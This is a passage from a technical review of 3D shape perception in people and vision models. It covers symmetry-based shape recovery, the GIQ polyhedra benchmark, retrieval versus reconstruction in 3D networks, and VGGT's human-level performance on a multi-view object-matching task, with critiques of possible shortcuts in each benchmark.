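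Beers and Pizlo moved from abstract solids to cars, aeroplanes, chairs and other everyday objects. Three observers, again including an author, looked with one eye at a still image and adjusted only the aspect ratio of a rotating symmetric solid. They also judged two kinds of polyhedra, one built from rectangular boxes and one with no right angles. Each kind of object had 100 trials in orthographic projection and 100 in perspective.

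For everyday objects, the median error in aspect ratio was between 11% and 23%, depending on the observer and the projection. If the true *s* is 45 degrees, this is an angular error of about three to six degrees. The rectangular polyhedra gave similar results, but the polyhedra without right angles were clearly harder. The angles chosen by different observers also correlated less for these polyhedra (0.75 to 0.82) than for the other objects (0.91 to 0.97). Perspective images gave slightly better results than orthographic ones, but they were also about three times as large, so some of the benefit could come from size.

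The model for this study combines four estimates of *s*: one from each compactness formula, one from a second symmetry plane and one from the vanishing point. If *s*ₚ is the estimate from the vanishing point and *s*ᵣ is a weighted combination of the other three, the model's answer is

*s* = *λs*ₚ + (1 − *λ*)*s*ᵣ,

where *λ* grows with the size of the image, because larger images usually contain stronger perspective. The model's angles correlate with the observers' at 0.92 to 0.98 for everyday and rectangular objects and at 0.74 to 0.93 for the rest, which is about as well as the observers correlate with each other.

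Beers and Pizlo gave this model the image positions of points all over the object, as if the object were transparent, and a list of which points were mirror images of each other. They also fitted its weights separately to each observer and each kind of object. The high correlations therefore show which assumptions can predict people's judgements, but not that a machine could recover these shapes from the pictures people saw.

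### Evidence that people don't rely on symmetry

Yu and colleagues point out that an observer could do the adjustment task by ignoring the still object and adjusting the rotating one until it looks right. In Li's earlier experiments, every available setting was symmetric and the correct one was always the most compact, so someone who made the rotating object as compact as possible would appear to see the still object accurately. When experimenters repeated the task without the still object, the results were the same.

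That control is a serious problem for the earlier experiments, and the same worry applies to later ones. In the study with cars and aeroplanes, observers could have adjusted a rotating car until its proportions looked right for a car, or a box until its corners looked square. Errors were largest for the polyhedra that offered neither clue. Beers and Pizlo doubt that people know the proportions of a particular aeroplane to within 23%. Familiarity can't explain success with unfamiliar boxes, but right angles might. The symmetry theory can also explain the larger errors, because the harder polyhedra lacked a true second symmetry plane. Repeating the task without the still image would help to distinguish between these explanations.

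Jayadevan and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection, since they deliberately varied how compact the solids were and allowed asymmetric settings. But the observers' settings were closer to the shapes the model predicted than to the real solids. This would happen if a preference for compact, symmetric shapes affected how observers saw the still solids, but also if they just made the rotating solid compact and symmetric.

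In their own experiment, Yu and colleagues relied on a well-known error of human vision instead of rotating objects. Distant objects seen with two eyes look squashed in depth. If people use symmetry to recover shape, they should be able to correct this error for a symmetric solid, because squashing it in depth makes it visibly asymmetric from a suitable angle. The researchers chose the most suitable angle, with the symmetry plane at 45 degrees to the line of sight.

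Thirteen observers, including the three authors, viewed ten symmetric polyhedra and 30 asymmetric versions, made by moving every corner about 10% of the object's size in a random direction. Each polyhedron appeared at a simulated distance of 0.7, 1.5 or 2.3 metres. Observers stretched or squashed a second copy, always shown at 1.5 metres, until the two shapes appeared to match. Distance had its usual effect on both kinds of object and accounted for 63% of the variation within observers. Symmetry accounted for less than 1%, including any influence it had on the effect of distance. The data were about 11 times more probable if symmetry had no effect than if it had a medium-sized one, but only 4.7 times more probable than if it had a small one, so symmetry could still help a little.

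In another study, the same researchers asked people to adjust the depth of a single solid until it looked symmetric. People made large errors, which varied a lot from person to person. Two solids that differ by 20% in depth, one symmetric and one not, are hard to tell apart even with both eyes. Stretching a solid in depth leaves its mirror lines almost parallel in the image at every setting, so the parallel-line shortcut could not give people the answer, and the task is close to an ideal control for it.

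Pizlo's side objects on principle to experiments of this kind. *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception* argues that shape is what stays the same when an object turns, so a test of shape perception has to show the object from more than one direction. A test that shows it from only one may instead measure how well people see depth. Yu and colleagues showed both solids in the same orientation. Sawada and Pizlo published a response to these experiments, and Petrov, Yu and Todd (2022) replied in *Are Mirror-Symmetric Objects of Special Importance for 3D Shape Perception?*

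The difficulty remains despite this objection, because the ratio of an object's depth to its width is part of its shape. A wrong ratio turns these symmetric solids into asymmetric ones, and observers who were using symmetry ought to notice the change. But people in the experiment had depth information from using both eyes, which may have outweighed symmetry. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people rely on symmetry when they have only a flat picture, as most vision models do.

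Even in flat pictures, people may favor other assumptions over symmetry. Sugihara and Pinna (2022), in *Rectangularity Is Stronger Than Symmetry in Interpreting 2D Pictures as 3D Objects*, showed people wireframe and shaded pictures that could be seen either as symmetric objects or as objects made of rectangular boxes. They asked whether each object was mirror symmetric and whether its parts were rectangular, and concluded that people usually favor right angles. A commentary, *Rectangularity is stronger than symmetry in interpreting 2D pictures*, objects that the pictures also allowed other symmetric interpretations, which Sugihara and Pinna hadn't considered. It also points out that the shading in one picture couldn't have come from the intended symmetric solid unless its two halves had different surfaces. These objections make it unclear how well the pictures test right angles against symmetry.

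*The many facets of shape* criticises Pizlo's model, which represents a polyhedron as a list of corner positions and the connections between them, for not explaining why people find it harder to see a change in aspect ratio than a new bump on a surface. Aspect ratio is the one property that symmetry leaves undetermined in an orthographic image. If people are often unsure of it, they may have recovered everything about a solid except its proportions, or they may be recognising the solid by its parts and how they connect, without ever calculating its depths.

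## Recognising the symmetry of solid objects in photographs

Recovering a solid from its symmetry works only if the solid is symmetric, so a model must also be able to detect symmetry from the picture. *GIQ* (Michalkiewicz, Sokhal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, tests whether image networks have information about symmetry. It uses polyhedra because mathematicians know each one's exact symmetries. It also tests whether models can match two views of a solid, name it and rebuild it in 3D.

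### The solids and their pictures

GIQ contains 224 polyhedra. The five Platonic solids, such as the cube, have identical regular polygons for faces and look the same at every corner. The 13 Archimedean solids also look the same at every corner, but their faces are two or three kinds of regular polygon. Swapping the corners and faces of an Archimedean solid gives one of the 13 Catalan solids, whose faces are identical but irregular. The 92 Johnson solids are convex and have regular faces, but their corners differ. The other 101 are non-convex, and many look like stars or several solids pushed through each other.

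Michalkiewicz and colleagues rendered each solid from 20 random viewpoints, with a plain yellowish surface and even lighting. Piotr Pawlikowski, one of the researchers, also built paper models of a large subset of the solids, which took from a few hours to several months each. The researchers photographed these models, and the project page for *GIQ* lists 3,371 indoor pictures and 3,601 outdoor ones, some taken in snow.

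### Quarter turns, fifth turns and opposite points

The benchmark's symmetry test covers three properties. A solid has 4-fold rotational symmetry if a quarter turn about some axis leaves it unchanged. If the axis runs along *z*, the turn moves each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (−*y*, *x*, *z*). A solid has 5-fold rotational symmetry if a 72-degree turn about some axis leaves it unchanged. A solid has central symmetry if every point has a matching point directly opposite it through the centre, so moving each (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (−*x*, −*y*, −*z*) leaves the solid unchanged.

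A cube is centrally symmetric and has three 4-fold axes, each through the centres of two opposite faces, but no 5-fold axis. A regular dodecahedron, which has 12 pentagonal faces, is also centrally symmetric. Its six axes through the centres of opposite faces are 5-fold, and it has no 4-fold axis. A tetrahedron is not centrally symmetric and has no 4-fold or 5-fold axis. *KASALv2* (2026) lists the highest-order axis in each family of rotational symmetry, which is 4-fold for the cube's family and 5-fold for the dodecahedron's.

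A photograph rarely shows a solid object's symmetries directly. A cube photographed with one corner pointing straight at the camera has a hexagonal outline, and its three visible faces repeat every 120 degrees. A program that rotated this picture by 90 degrees and compared it with the original would find a mismatch, although the cube has 4-fold symmetry.

### Training on renderings and testing on photographs

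Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the three symmetries from each network's features for the renderings, then tested the probes on renderings and photographs. They divided the solids into five groups and trained five times, each time leaving out one group for testing. More flexible probes gave about the same average results.

They scored the probes by balanced accuracy:

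balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of symmetric cases right) + ½ × (share of other cases right).

Balanced accuracy matters here because the symmetries are unevenly distributed. The researchers left out the Johnson solids, which leaves 132 solids. Based on their known symmetries, 29 have a 4-fold axis, 99 have a 5-fold axis and four have neither. If the test used all 132, a probe that always predicted "no 4-fold axis" would be right 78% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

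The project page has scores for nine networks, though it doesn't mention the five-way division. Each cell gives balanced accuracy on renderings, then on photographs:

| Network | Central | 5-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 85%, 73% | 97%, 85% | 96%, 93% |
| ConvNeXt (CNN) | 76%, 62% | 93%, 85% | 90%, 76% |
| CLIP | 82%, 74% | 80%, 78% | 74%, 69% |
| SigLIP | 69%, 59% | 86%, 79% | 78%, 74% |
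| SAM (trained to outline objects) | 74%, 73% | 79%, 68% | 68%, 59% |
| DINO (predecessor of DINOv2) | 66%, 62% | 88%, 71% | 87%, 61% |
| Average of all nine | 75%, 67% | 85%, 76% | 78%, 70% |

The 93% is the score of the best network, DINOv2, on the symmetry it recognised best. The other eight networks average 67% on the same photographs. Still, 93% is a strong result for a probe trained only on plain yellow renderings, and DINOv2's accuracy fell just three points when the test moved from renderings to photographs with real paper, daylight and snow. Michalkiewicz and colleagues conclude that DINOv2's features capture basic 3D structure even though its training included no 3D data.

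The columns for 4-fold and 5-fold symmetry aren't independent evidence for this. If the experiment used all 132 solids, the two questions have opposite answers for 128 of them, so both probes mostly had to separate the cube's family from the dodecahedron's. The gaps between the two columns, such as 85% against 93% for DINOv2, probably come from noise and the four solids with neither symmetry.

Ji and Guerzhoy, in *Shape-Based Features Complement CLIP Features And Features Learned from Voxels*, trained a network to predict symmetry descriptors of everyday objects from CLIP's features for 12 views of each object. The predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.68 with the true descriptors, where 1 is perfect agreement in direction. Adding the descriptors to CLIP's features raised a linear classifier's accuracy on 440 kinds of object from 55.7% to 62.4%. This suggests that CLIP's features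 contain only part of the information about symmetry, but the descriptors come from a network that uses depth images, so depth rather than symmetry may explain some of the improvement.

### Squares, pentagons and the control items

A probe might pass the symmetry test by detecting the shapes of the faces. A cube has square faces and 4-fold axes, and a dodecahedron has pentagonal faces and 5-fold axes. If most of the other solids follow this pattern, a probe can associate squares with 4-fold symmetry and pentagons with 5-fold symmetry, without information about how the faces fit together in 3D. Testing on unseen solids doesn't prevent this, because a new solid usually has familiar faces. Michalkiewicz and colleagues don't raise this objection when they interpret the result, but it follows from the list of solids.

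The rule can be made to work very well on the 18 Platonic and Archimedean solids. Suppose a program answers "4-fold" whenever it detects a square or an octagon and no pentagon or decagon. Eight of the 18 solids have 4-fold axes, and the program is right about seven of them, missing only the octahedron, whose faces are all triangles. It is right about all ten of the others. Its balanced accuracy is

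½ × 7/8 + ½ × 10/10 = 94%.

A linear probe could do the same by giving squares and octagons positive weights and pentagons and decagons larger negative ones. The result is close to DINOv2's 93% only by coincidence, since the set of solids used to test the networks was different and more varied. But the calculation shows that a network could score in the nineties without representing any axis.

Some solids would expose the shortcut:

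| Solid | Faces | Simple face rule | True axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 6 squares | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Dodecahedron | 12 pentagons | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Octahedron | 8 triangles | Neither | 4-fold |
| Rhombicosidodecahedron | 20 triangles, 30 squares, 12 pentagons | Both | 5-fold |
| Truncated icosidodecahedron | 30 squares, 20 hexagons, 12 decagons | 4-fold | 5-fold |
| Pentagonal icositetrahedron | 24 irregular pentagons | 5-fold | 4-fold |

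In the rhombicosidodecahedron, each square touches two triangles and two pentagons, which alternate around it. A quarter turn about the centre of the square would move a triangle to where a pentagon was, so no 4-fold axis passes through it. A half turn maps the solid onto itself, so the axis is 2-fold. To identify the axis correctly, a model has to relate the square to its neighbours, and ultimately to the rest of the solid.

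Even this solid is an imperfect control, because a probe that gives pentagons a large negative weight would reject a 4-fold axis for the wrong reason. The truncated icosidodecahedron is better because it has squares and no pentagons, although a probe could still use its decagons. The pentagonal icositetrahedron has 4-fold axes through the corners where four faces meet. A probe that associates any five-sided face with 5-fold symmetry will get this solid's symmetry wrong, but one that detects only regular pentagons may not.

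Counting faces is another possible shortcut. One Catalan solid has 24 kite-shaped faces and 4-fold symmetry, and another has 60 kite-shaped faces and 5-fold symmetry. The two kites have different angles, but a program that only detects that the faces are kites could still separate the solids, because the second has a much finer surface pattern. Solids in the dodecahedron's family tend to have more faces, so a probe could partly succeed by measuring how fine the pattern is, which comes close to using texture. The dodecahedron, with its 12 large faces, and the snub cube, which has 38 faces but belongs to the cube's family, would be good controls.

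Average accuracy over all the test solids can't show whether a network passes these controls, because getting both the rhombicosidodecahedron and the truncated icosidodecahedron wrong on the 4-fold question would lower balanced accuracy by only about one point. Michalkiewicz and colleagues have released their images and 3D models as the *GIQ Benchmark* (2026) dataset, so other researchers could train the same probes and score these solids separately.

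Face shape is much less useful for central symmetry. The cuboctahedron and the snub cube both consist of squares and triangles, but only the cuboctahedron is centrally symmetric. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt also did worst on central symmetry, as one would expect if face shape helped them with the other two properties. CLIP and SAM don't fit this pattern, since CLIP did best on central symmetry in renderings and SAM did best on it in photographs.

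Central symmetry also has a two-dimensional shortcut, comparable to checking whether mirror lines are parallel. In an orthographic image, opposite points (*x*, *y*, *z*) and (−*x*, −*y*, −*z*) land at (*x*, *y*) and (−*x*, −*y*). The outline of a centrally symmetric solid therefore looks the same after a 180-degree turn, whatever the viewpoint, and a program could check for this without computing any depth. It would make some mistakes, because a tetrahedron, which lacks central symmetry, can have a square outline when seen from the middle of an edge, and perspective slightly distorts the outlines of nearby objects.

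### Why the Johnson solids matter

Michalkiewicz and colleagues excluded the Johnson solids because some viewing angles leave their symmetry ambiguous. This was reasonable, but it removed the cleanest controls. For example, rotating three caps of a rhombicosidodecahedron by 36 degrees, where each cap is a pentagon and the faces around it, produces a Johnson solid with the same 62 faces but none of the original's 5-fold axes. A probe that relies on a list of faces must produce the same output for both solids, just as a model that ignores the order of the pieces must produce the same output for both pictures of a visual anagram.

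Another Johnson solid can be used in the same way to test central symmetry. It is made by turning one cap of a rhombicuboctahedron, which has 18 squares and 8 triangles, by 45 degrees. The turn keeps the same faces and the same combination of faces at each corner, but removes the central symmetry.

These items need careful photography because a camera can't show a turned cap on the far side of the solid. When the cap is hidden, the ordinary solid and the altered one look identical, so geometric skill can't reliably tell them apart. Michalkiewicz and colleagues argue that for highly symmetric classes like the Archimedean solids, one view contains all the necessary information. That is true if the observer can assume that the solid belongs to one of those classes, and the argument relies heavily on that assumption. A fair test would use only photographs that show a turned cap and the faces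 next to it.

### Matching a rendering to a photograph

In GIQ's rotation-matching task, a model receives two pictures and must decide whether they show the same polyhedron from different directions. The frozen network computes features *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the two pictures, and a small non-linear probe classifies the absolute differences |*e*₁ − *e*₂|. On ordinary pairs of renderings, split 80% for training and 20% for testing, accuracy was between 93% and 98%.

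That score is easy to reach without comparing shapes in any detail, because most pairs of different solids have different numbers of faces, or one has spikes and the other doesn't. Michalkiewicz and colleagues therefore picked out pairs of solids that look alike. One pair is the small cubicuboctahedron and the small rhombihexahedron, which have the same corners and edges but different faces. In the harder version of the task, the probe also had to match a rendering with a photograph.

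On these hard pairs, where guessing would give 50%, SigLIP scored 69%, DINOv2 scored 67%, and most of the other networks scored about 60% or less. Forty-two people answered 20 hard questions each, with up to 30 seconds per question, and averaged 68%. They also got 98% on five easy questions, so they understood the task.

The best network, SigLIP, therefore did as well as the average person. The individual scores are weak evidence that some people are far better at this than SigLIP. Michalkiewicz and colleagues stress that 68% of the participants beat it and that the top participants got 90%, but 14 right answers out of 20 were enough to beat it. If every participant had had the same ability, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 11.

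The task is usually called "mental rotation", after Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler's 1971 experiments with block figures. A model could score well without rotating anything, by comparing the visible faces in each image and how they join. It may also score poorly despite having the information, because the result can depend on which layer the probe reads. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) probed four kinds of transformer layer by layer, with block figures, text and realistic objects. Middle layers did better than final ones, and networks trained on images alone captured geometric structure better than those trained on labels. Accuracy fell as rotations became more complex and as more of an object was hidden.

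Rotation is still difficult for VLMs that have to answer in words. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), which uses a different rotation task, accuracy for a 90-degree turn ranged from 3.5% for GLM to 40.1% for Claude. The correlation between getting the 90-degree and 180-degree questions right for the same scene was 0.39 for people and about 0.2 for the leading models, so the models may rely less on a single method that works for both angles.

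### Naming a polyhedron

Michalkiewicz and colleagues also showed pictures of the solids to four VLMs from early 2025 and asked the models to name each solid, without training them on the task. OpenAI's o3 named every Platonic solid correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a perfect score on the Kepler–Poinsot solids, the four regular star polyhedra. All four models, including o4-mini-high and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did badly on the Johnson and Catalan solids, the compounds and the non-convex uniform solids.

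These scores depend on both recognising shapes and knowing their names. Someone who could draw a disdyakis triacontahedron from behind after seeing one photograph would get no credit without knowing what it is called. A model can also get credit without recognising the geometry, by calling something a cube because it looks like other pictures with that caption. The classes with high scores are small and well known, which fits an explanation based on vocabulary, but they also include some of the simplest shapes, which may be easier to recognise.

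To find out what was limiting the models, Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked them to reason step by step and gave them three views of each solid, but neither change helped much. They also tested language models that receive the solid's true 3D form as a cloud of points, and these were no better at naming the solids than the general-purpose VLMs. The researchers interpret this as a sign that current models need better ways to represent geometry. But the point clouds already supply the shape, so the problem could equally be with the names. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the point-cloud models also differ from the VLMs in their language training.

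The models' written reasoning is more informative than their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly described the faces and colours of a solid with hollows, but then called it a cuboctahedron, which is convex. o4-mini-high correctly reported pentagons on another solid, but added hexagons that weren't there and blamed the viewpoint. Recognising hollows and hexagons doesn't require knowing rare words. Asking directly how many sides each face has, or whether the solid has any hollows, would measure these mistakes without requiring the model to name the solid.

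All four models are several generations old, and late-2026 models seem to have no published scores on this task. Newer models might name far more of the solids, but a higher score would raise the same question about vocabulary.

### Rebuilding the solid from one picture

A more demanding test is to have a model reconstruct the whole solid, which requires it to predict the position of every surface. Michalkiewicz and colleagues gave three reconstruction programs a rendering and a photograph of each of three solids: a cube, a star-shaped great dodecahedron and a small cubicuboctahedron. They first removed the photographs' backgrounds to match the programs' training conditions.

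Shap-E, which OpenAI trained on several million 3D models, reconstructed the rendered cube but failed on the photographed one. OpenLRM produced plausible versions of simple rendered shapes but did much worse on photographs and complex solids, even though its training data included similar shapes. Stable Fast 3D often got the front of a solid right but not its sides and back.

The last failure is relevant to the symmetry result because Stable Fast 3D uses DINOv2 to process its input image. If a solid has 4-fold symmetry about a vertical axis, rotating the visible front by 90 and 180 degrees gives the sides and the back. So even if DINOv2's features contain information about symmetry, this program doesn't reliably use it to reconstruct the parts hidden from the camera. But the evidence is limited because Michalkiewicz and colleagues judged the reconstructions by eye, showed only three solids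 in the main comparison and used programs from 2023 and 2024.

### When retrieval passes for reconstruction

Even an accurate reconstruction may not show that a model worked out the shape from the picture. In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019) asked whether the leading networks of the time could be recognising an object and producing a similar shape from their training data. They used ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models of objects such as chairs, cars and aeroplanes, and measured how well each predicted shape overlapped the true one using intersection over union (IoU), which Hii's BiS3D also uses to compare two solids. IoU is the volume the solids share divided by the total volume they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match, and 0.6 for two identical cubes that start in the same position if one is moved sideways by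 a quarter of its width.

The researchers built two programs that can't reconstruct anything. The first sorts the training shapes into 500 clusters and computes an average shape for each. It then assigns a new image to a cluster and returns that cluster's average shape. The second, a retrieval program, gives every training shape a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for similar shapes, and trains a ResNet-50 to predict the list from an image. For a new image, it returns the training shape whose list is closest to the prediction.

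Retrieval had a higher average IoU than all three reconstruction networks (AtlasNet, OGN and Matryoshka Networks) and the best results in 30 of the 55 classes. The clustering program also beat AtlasNet and OGN. In most classes, there was no statistically significant difference in the spread of scores between the networks and the two simple programs. Tatarchenko and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly recognise objects instead of reconstructing them.

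However, similar scores don't prove that two programs use the same method, because a network that reconstructs badly could have the same distribution of scores as one that retrieves fairly well. None of the programs was very accurate. Half of the retrieval program's answers had an IoU below 0.43, so it didn't need much precision to beat the networks.

The study firmly establishes that the benchmark couldn't distinguish the two methods. As a check, Tatarchenko and colleagues used each test object's true shape, which a real program wouldn't have, to find the closest shape in the training set. These nearest neighbours had a much higher IoU than the output of any of the networks. ShapeNet contains so many similar objects that recalling the right training shape is enough for a high score. Its chairs also all face the same way, so a network can learn what chairs usually look like in that position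 without working out where the camera is.

Tatarchenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with the answers in the camera's coordinates, so that a chair seen from two directions had two different correct answers. The scores of OGN and Matryoshka Networks fell slightly, while the retrieval program's fell more. They also switched to a stricter measure based on surfaces. If *P* is the percentage of predicted surface points that lie close to the true surface, and *Q* the percentage of true points that lie close to the predicted one, then

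F-score = 2*PQ* / (*P* + *Q*).

With "close" set at 1% of the volume's width, Matryoshka Networks had an F-score of 0.21 on baskets, compared with 0.15 for the nearest training shape. A network that just copied a stored basket would be unlikely to beat that shape's score, although the researchers chose the nearest shape by IoU, so another stored basket might have had a better F-score. These results suggest that the networks did some reconstruction, and that the original test offered little reward for doing more.

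How well retrieval works also depends on the input. *Detail Preserved Point Cloud Completion via Separated Feature Aggregation* (2020) ran a similar check on networks that fill in the missing parts of a 3D scan. Two standard networks had average F-scores of 0.65 and 0.62, compared with 0.44 for retrieval. But these networks start with measured positions on the object's surface, so they have much of the geometry that a program working from a single photograph has to infer.

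## Matching an object across viewpoints and surface materials

In matching tests, a model has to judge whether pictures show the same object, and it answers by picking a picture rather than naming or rebuilding anything. The objects are invented for the test, so a network can't rely on copying a stored example, as it can when reconstructing a chair. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, reported that a network called VGGT picks the right picture about as often as people do, without any training on the task. They conclude that human-level perception of 3D shape can emerge from training on several views of each scene. That conclusion may not follow if something in the pictures other than 3D shape could have led VGGT to the right answers.

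### The odd-one-out task

Each trial has three pictures. A and A′ show one object from different viewpoints, B shows a different object, and the task is to find B. A model that uses geometry would work out whether both pictures in a pair could show the same solid object. A model could also find B because B has a different texture, belongs to a different category, or lacks a small part visible in both A and A′.

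In a variant called match-to-sample, people see A and then choose between A′ and B, so guessing gives 50% instead of 33%. To put both variants on one scale, researchers use

normalised score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

A normalised score of 0% means chance performance, and 100% means every answer was correct. With three pictures to choose from, someone who is right 80% of the time gets a normalised score of 70%.

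### People and image models in 2024

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the MOCHI benchmark. It has more than 2,000 image triplets from four sources, with about 35,000 answers from over 500 people.

| Source | Objects | Surfaces | The odd object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barense | Everyday things and invented figures called greebles, on white | Full colour, texture kept | Similar or dissimilar to the other object |
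| Majaj | Animals, chairs, planes and faces, on random backgrounds | Greyscale | From a set of eight per category |
| ShapeNet | Lamps, cars, sofas and nine other classes, on grey | Greyscale, texture removed | From the same class |
| ShapeGen | Invented shapes, on grey | Greyscale, texture removed | Five levels of similarity |

In the Barense photographs, A and A′ show the same object, so they share a colour and texture that B may not have. Simple features like these are probably enough to solve the low-similarity trials. In the ShapeNet and ShapeGen pictures, all the objects have the same blank surface, so texture can't distinguish B from A and A′.

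People averaged a normalised score of 78%. The largest version of DINOv2 scored 44% and the largest CLIP 33%, while MAE, a model trained to fill in missing parts of images, stayed at chance. The researchers helped the models somewhat by training a linear classifier on other triplets from the same condition to separate same-object pairs from different-object pairs. DINOv2 scored close to people on low-similarity photographs and on the most dissimilar invented shapes. It fell to chance on high-similarity photographs and on the most similar invented shapes, where people still did fairly well. This suggests that its features capture coarse differences between objects but miss finer ones.

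People also took longer on the trials that the models got wrong. In earlier experiments, people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second did no better than vision models, so people's advantage seems to depend on having time to look back and forth.

### How VGGT works

CLIP and DINOv2 process each picture separately, while *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes in several at once. It uses DINOv2 to turn each picture into tokens, which then pass through 24 rounds of attention that alternate between exchanging information within each picture and across all of them. From these tokens, it predicts each camera's position, the depth and 3D surface location at every pixel, and where chosen points in one picture reappear in the others.

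Each training example for VGGT was a set of 2 to 24 pictures of one scene, and the training program compared VGGT's predictions with the known camera parameters and depths. The scenes included real and synthetic rooms, streets and objects. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa compare these training data to the information people get from having two eyes and moving around. Because every picture in a set came from the same scene, training never required VGGT to determine whether two pictures matched.

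VGGT also gives a confidence value *c* for the depth of each pixel. Leaving out a term for errors in the slope of the depth map, the training penalty for one pixel is

penalty = *c* · *e* − *α* log *c*,

where *e* is the size of the depth error and *α* is a constant. High confidence makes an error more expensive, but the second term rewards high confidence. If a certain kind of pixel has an average error of *e*, the lowest average penalty comes from setting

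*c* = *α* / *e*.

Training therefore lowers confidence wherever large depth errors are likely. *c* is not a true probability, and *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026) describes the method as a heuristic that balances accuracy against confidence.

### Finding the odd picture from depth confidence

A second view of the same object gives VGGT more information about depth, whereas a view of a different object should only make depth harder to estimate. Bonnen and colleagues therefore used VGGT's depth confidence to judge whether two pictures match. They ran the model on each of the three pairs of pictures in a trial and averaged the confidence over the pixels. They scored each picture by the average of its two pairs and chose the picture with the lowest score as the one that didn't match.

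Suppose the pair A and A′ gets a confidence of 5, A and B gets 3, and A′ and B gets 2. The averages are 4 for A, 3.5 for A′ and 2.5 for B, so the method correctly chooses B. Each picture is missing from one pair, so the method chooses the picture left out of the pair with the highest confidence.

Nobody trained VGGT or a classifier on the test pictures. Across 21 conditions, the normalised scores were:

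| | Normalised score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% | 3.7 |
| Humans | 78.9% | 3.0 |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5% | 4.9 |

In a three-way choice, these scores correspond to accuracies of about 89%, 86% and 52%. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

DINOv2-Large supplies VGGT's tokens, so the table compares VGGT's input with its output. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of multi-view training. DINOv2 was tested using only a similarity score between whole pictures, and in 2024 the same network scored 40% with a trained classifier, on a slightly different set of conditions. VGGT also processes the two pictures together, so it can compare them part by part. Matching DINOv2's individual tokens between pictures would be a fairer comparison.

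Bonnen and colleagues say their results show that multi-view learning is sufficient for human-level 3D perception. But of the multi-view models they tested, only VGGT reached the human level, while DUSt3R, MASt3R and π³ did not. Differences in size and training data may account for some of this. In *VGGT-Ω*, the paper on VGGT's successor, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of such models rises predictably with both.

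Depth confidence also depends on how easy each picture is by itself. If it depended only on that, and the two views of an object were always equally easy, the rule would choose B whenever B was the harder object, which would happen half the time. That would give a normalised score of 25% without any matching, which is far below 83%. Researchers could measure the effect directly by running VGGT on each picture alone.

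### Human errors and reaction times

VGGT tends to have trouble with the same trials as people. For each trial, Bonnen and colleagues computed a margin, using the picture that VGGT had chosen as B:

margin = *c*(A, A′) − ½ [*c*(A, B) + *c*(A′, B)].

The trials were sorted by margin into 30 groups. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group with the smallest margins and 92.5% of the time in the group with the largest. The correlation between margin and human accuracy across groups was 0.83, but averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual trials, so the margin predicts human accuracy on a single trial much less well.

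The reaction-time analysis used the similarity between the pictures' features at each of VGGT's 24 layers. A trial's solution layer is the earliest layer at which this comparison gives the right answer and continues to do so in every later layer. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each one-layer increase in the solution layer. Average reaction times for the groups ranged from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds, and their correlation with the solution layer was 0.80.

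Both results could arise because some trials are harder than others. With confidence held constant, the correlation between solution layer and reaction time was only 0.16. With so many trials, that is too large to be chance, but it accounts for less than 3% of the remaining variation. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the match may come from shared difficulty rather than a shared method, since people move their eyes between the pictures and VGGT processes them in a single pass.

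### What the blank surfaces rule out

Surface texture can explain very little of VGGT's score. The 2026 study lists no conditions with random backgrounds, and removing the four that had them from MOCHI's original 25 leaves 21, the number Bonnen and colleagues analysed. So 17 of the 21 seem to have used objects without texture. Even if VGGT had scored 100% on the other four, which used photographs, it would have needed to average 79% on the 17 to reach 83.0% overall.

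The invented shapes rule out two more shortcuts. A model can't match them by category, because they have none, and VGGT can't remember them from training, because a program generated them. Everyday chairs and cars may have been more familiar to VGGT, since its training data included artists' computer models of objects. Bonnen and colleagues found that VGGT scored close to people on both invented and everyday objects, and that VGGT and people did far better than DINOv2 on both.

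VGGT's task was probably easier without the random backgrounds. On a plain background, almost all the differences between two pictures are in the objects. With random backgrounds, A might show a chair above a mountain range and A′ the same chair above a beach. Much of the picture wouldn't match even though the chair did, which could lower the average confidence for every pair.

Even on a blank surface, a small patch can show the corner of an armrest or a dent with a shadow in it. If A and A′ both show the dent and B has none, a model can match them by that patch alone. It has to recognize the dent from another angle, but it doesn't need the shape of the whole object. The best control would be a B made of the same parts as A in a different arrangement, like the polyhedra with one cap turned. High-similarity trials come closest to this, but two similar objects can still differ in one conspicuous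 part.

Shading could even act as a texture. If the lights stay fixed while the camera moves, each point on a matt surface keeps the same brightness, so A and A′ share a pattern of light and dark. Lighting A′ from a new direction would remove this cue. The angle between the views would also be informative. The human scores from 2024 covered ShapeNet objects rotated by about 20 to 165 degrees. When A and A′ show nearly opposite sides of an object, they share little visible surface, so a model that matches patches should do badly, but a model that infers the hidden side might still succeed.

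### How VGGT matches parts of an object

Bonnen and colleagues picked points on A by hand and mapped where VGGT's attention from each point went in the other picture. In the first layer, the attention maps hardly differed between points or between objects. By layer 15, a point on one part of a chair drew attention to the same part of the chair in A′, although that part was in a different place. The maps for B looked different. These are a few examples that the researchers judged by eye, but they suggest that VGGT compares objects by finding corresponding parts.

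Other studies have found similar signals in pictures of whole scenes. According to *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (2026), attention in layer 22 peaks at the corresponding place when two pictures overlap and stays low when they don't. *What VGGT Knows About Overlap* (2026) found that layer 17 was the most useful for rejecting pairs with no common view, and that attention in the second picture of such a pair was spread out.

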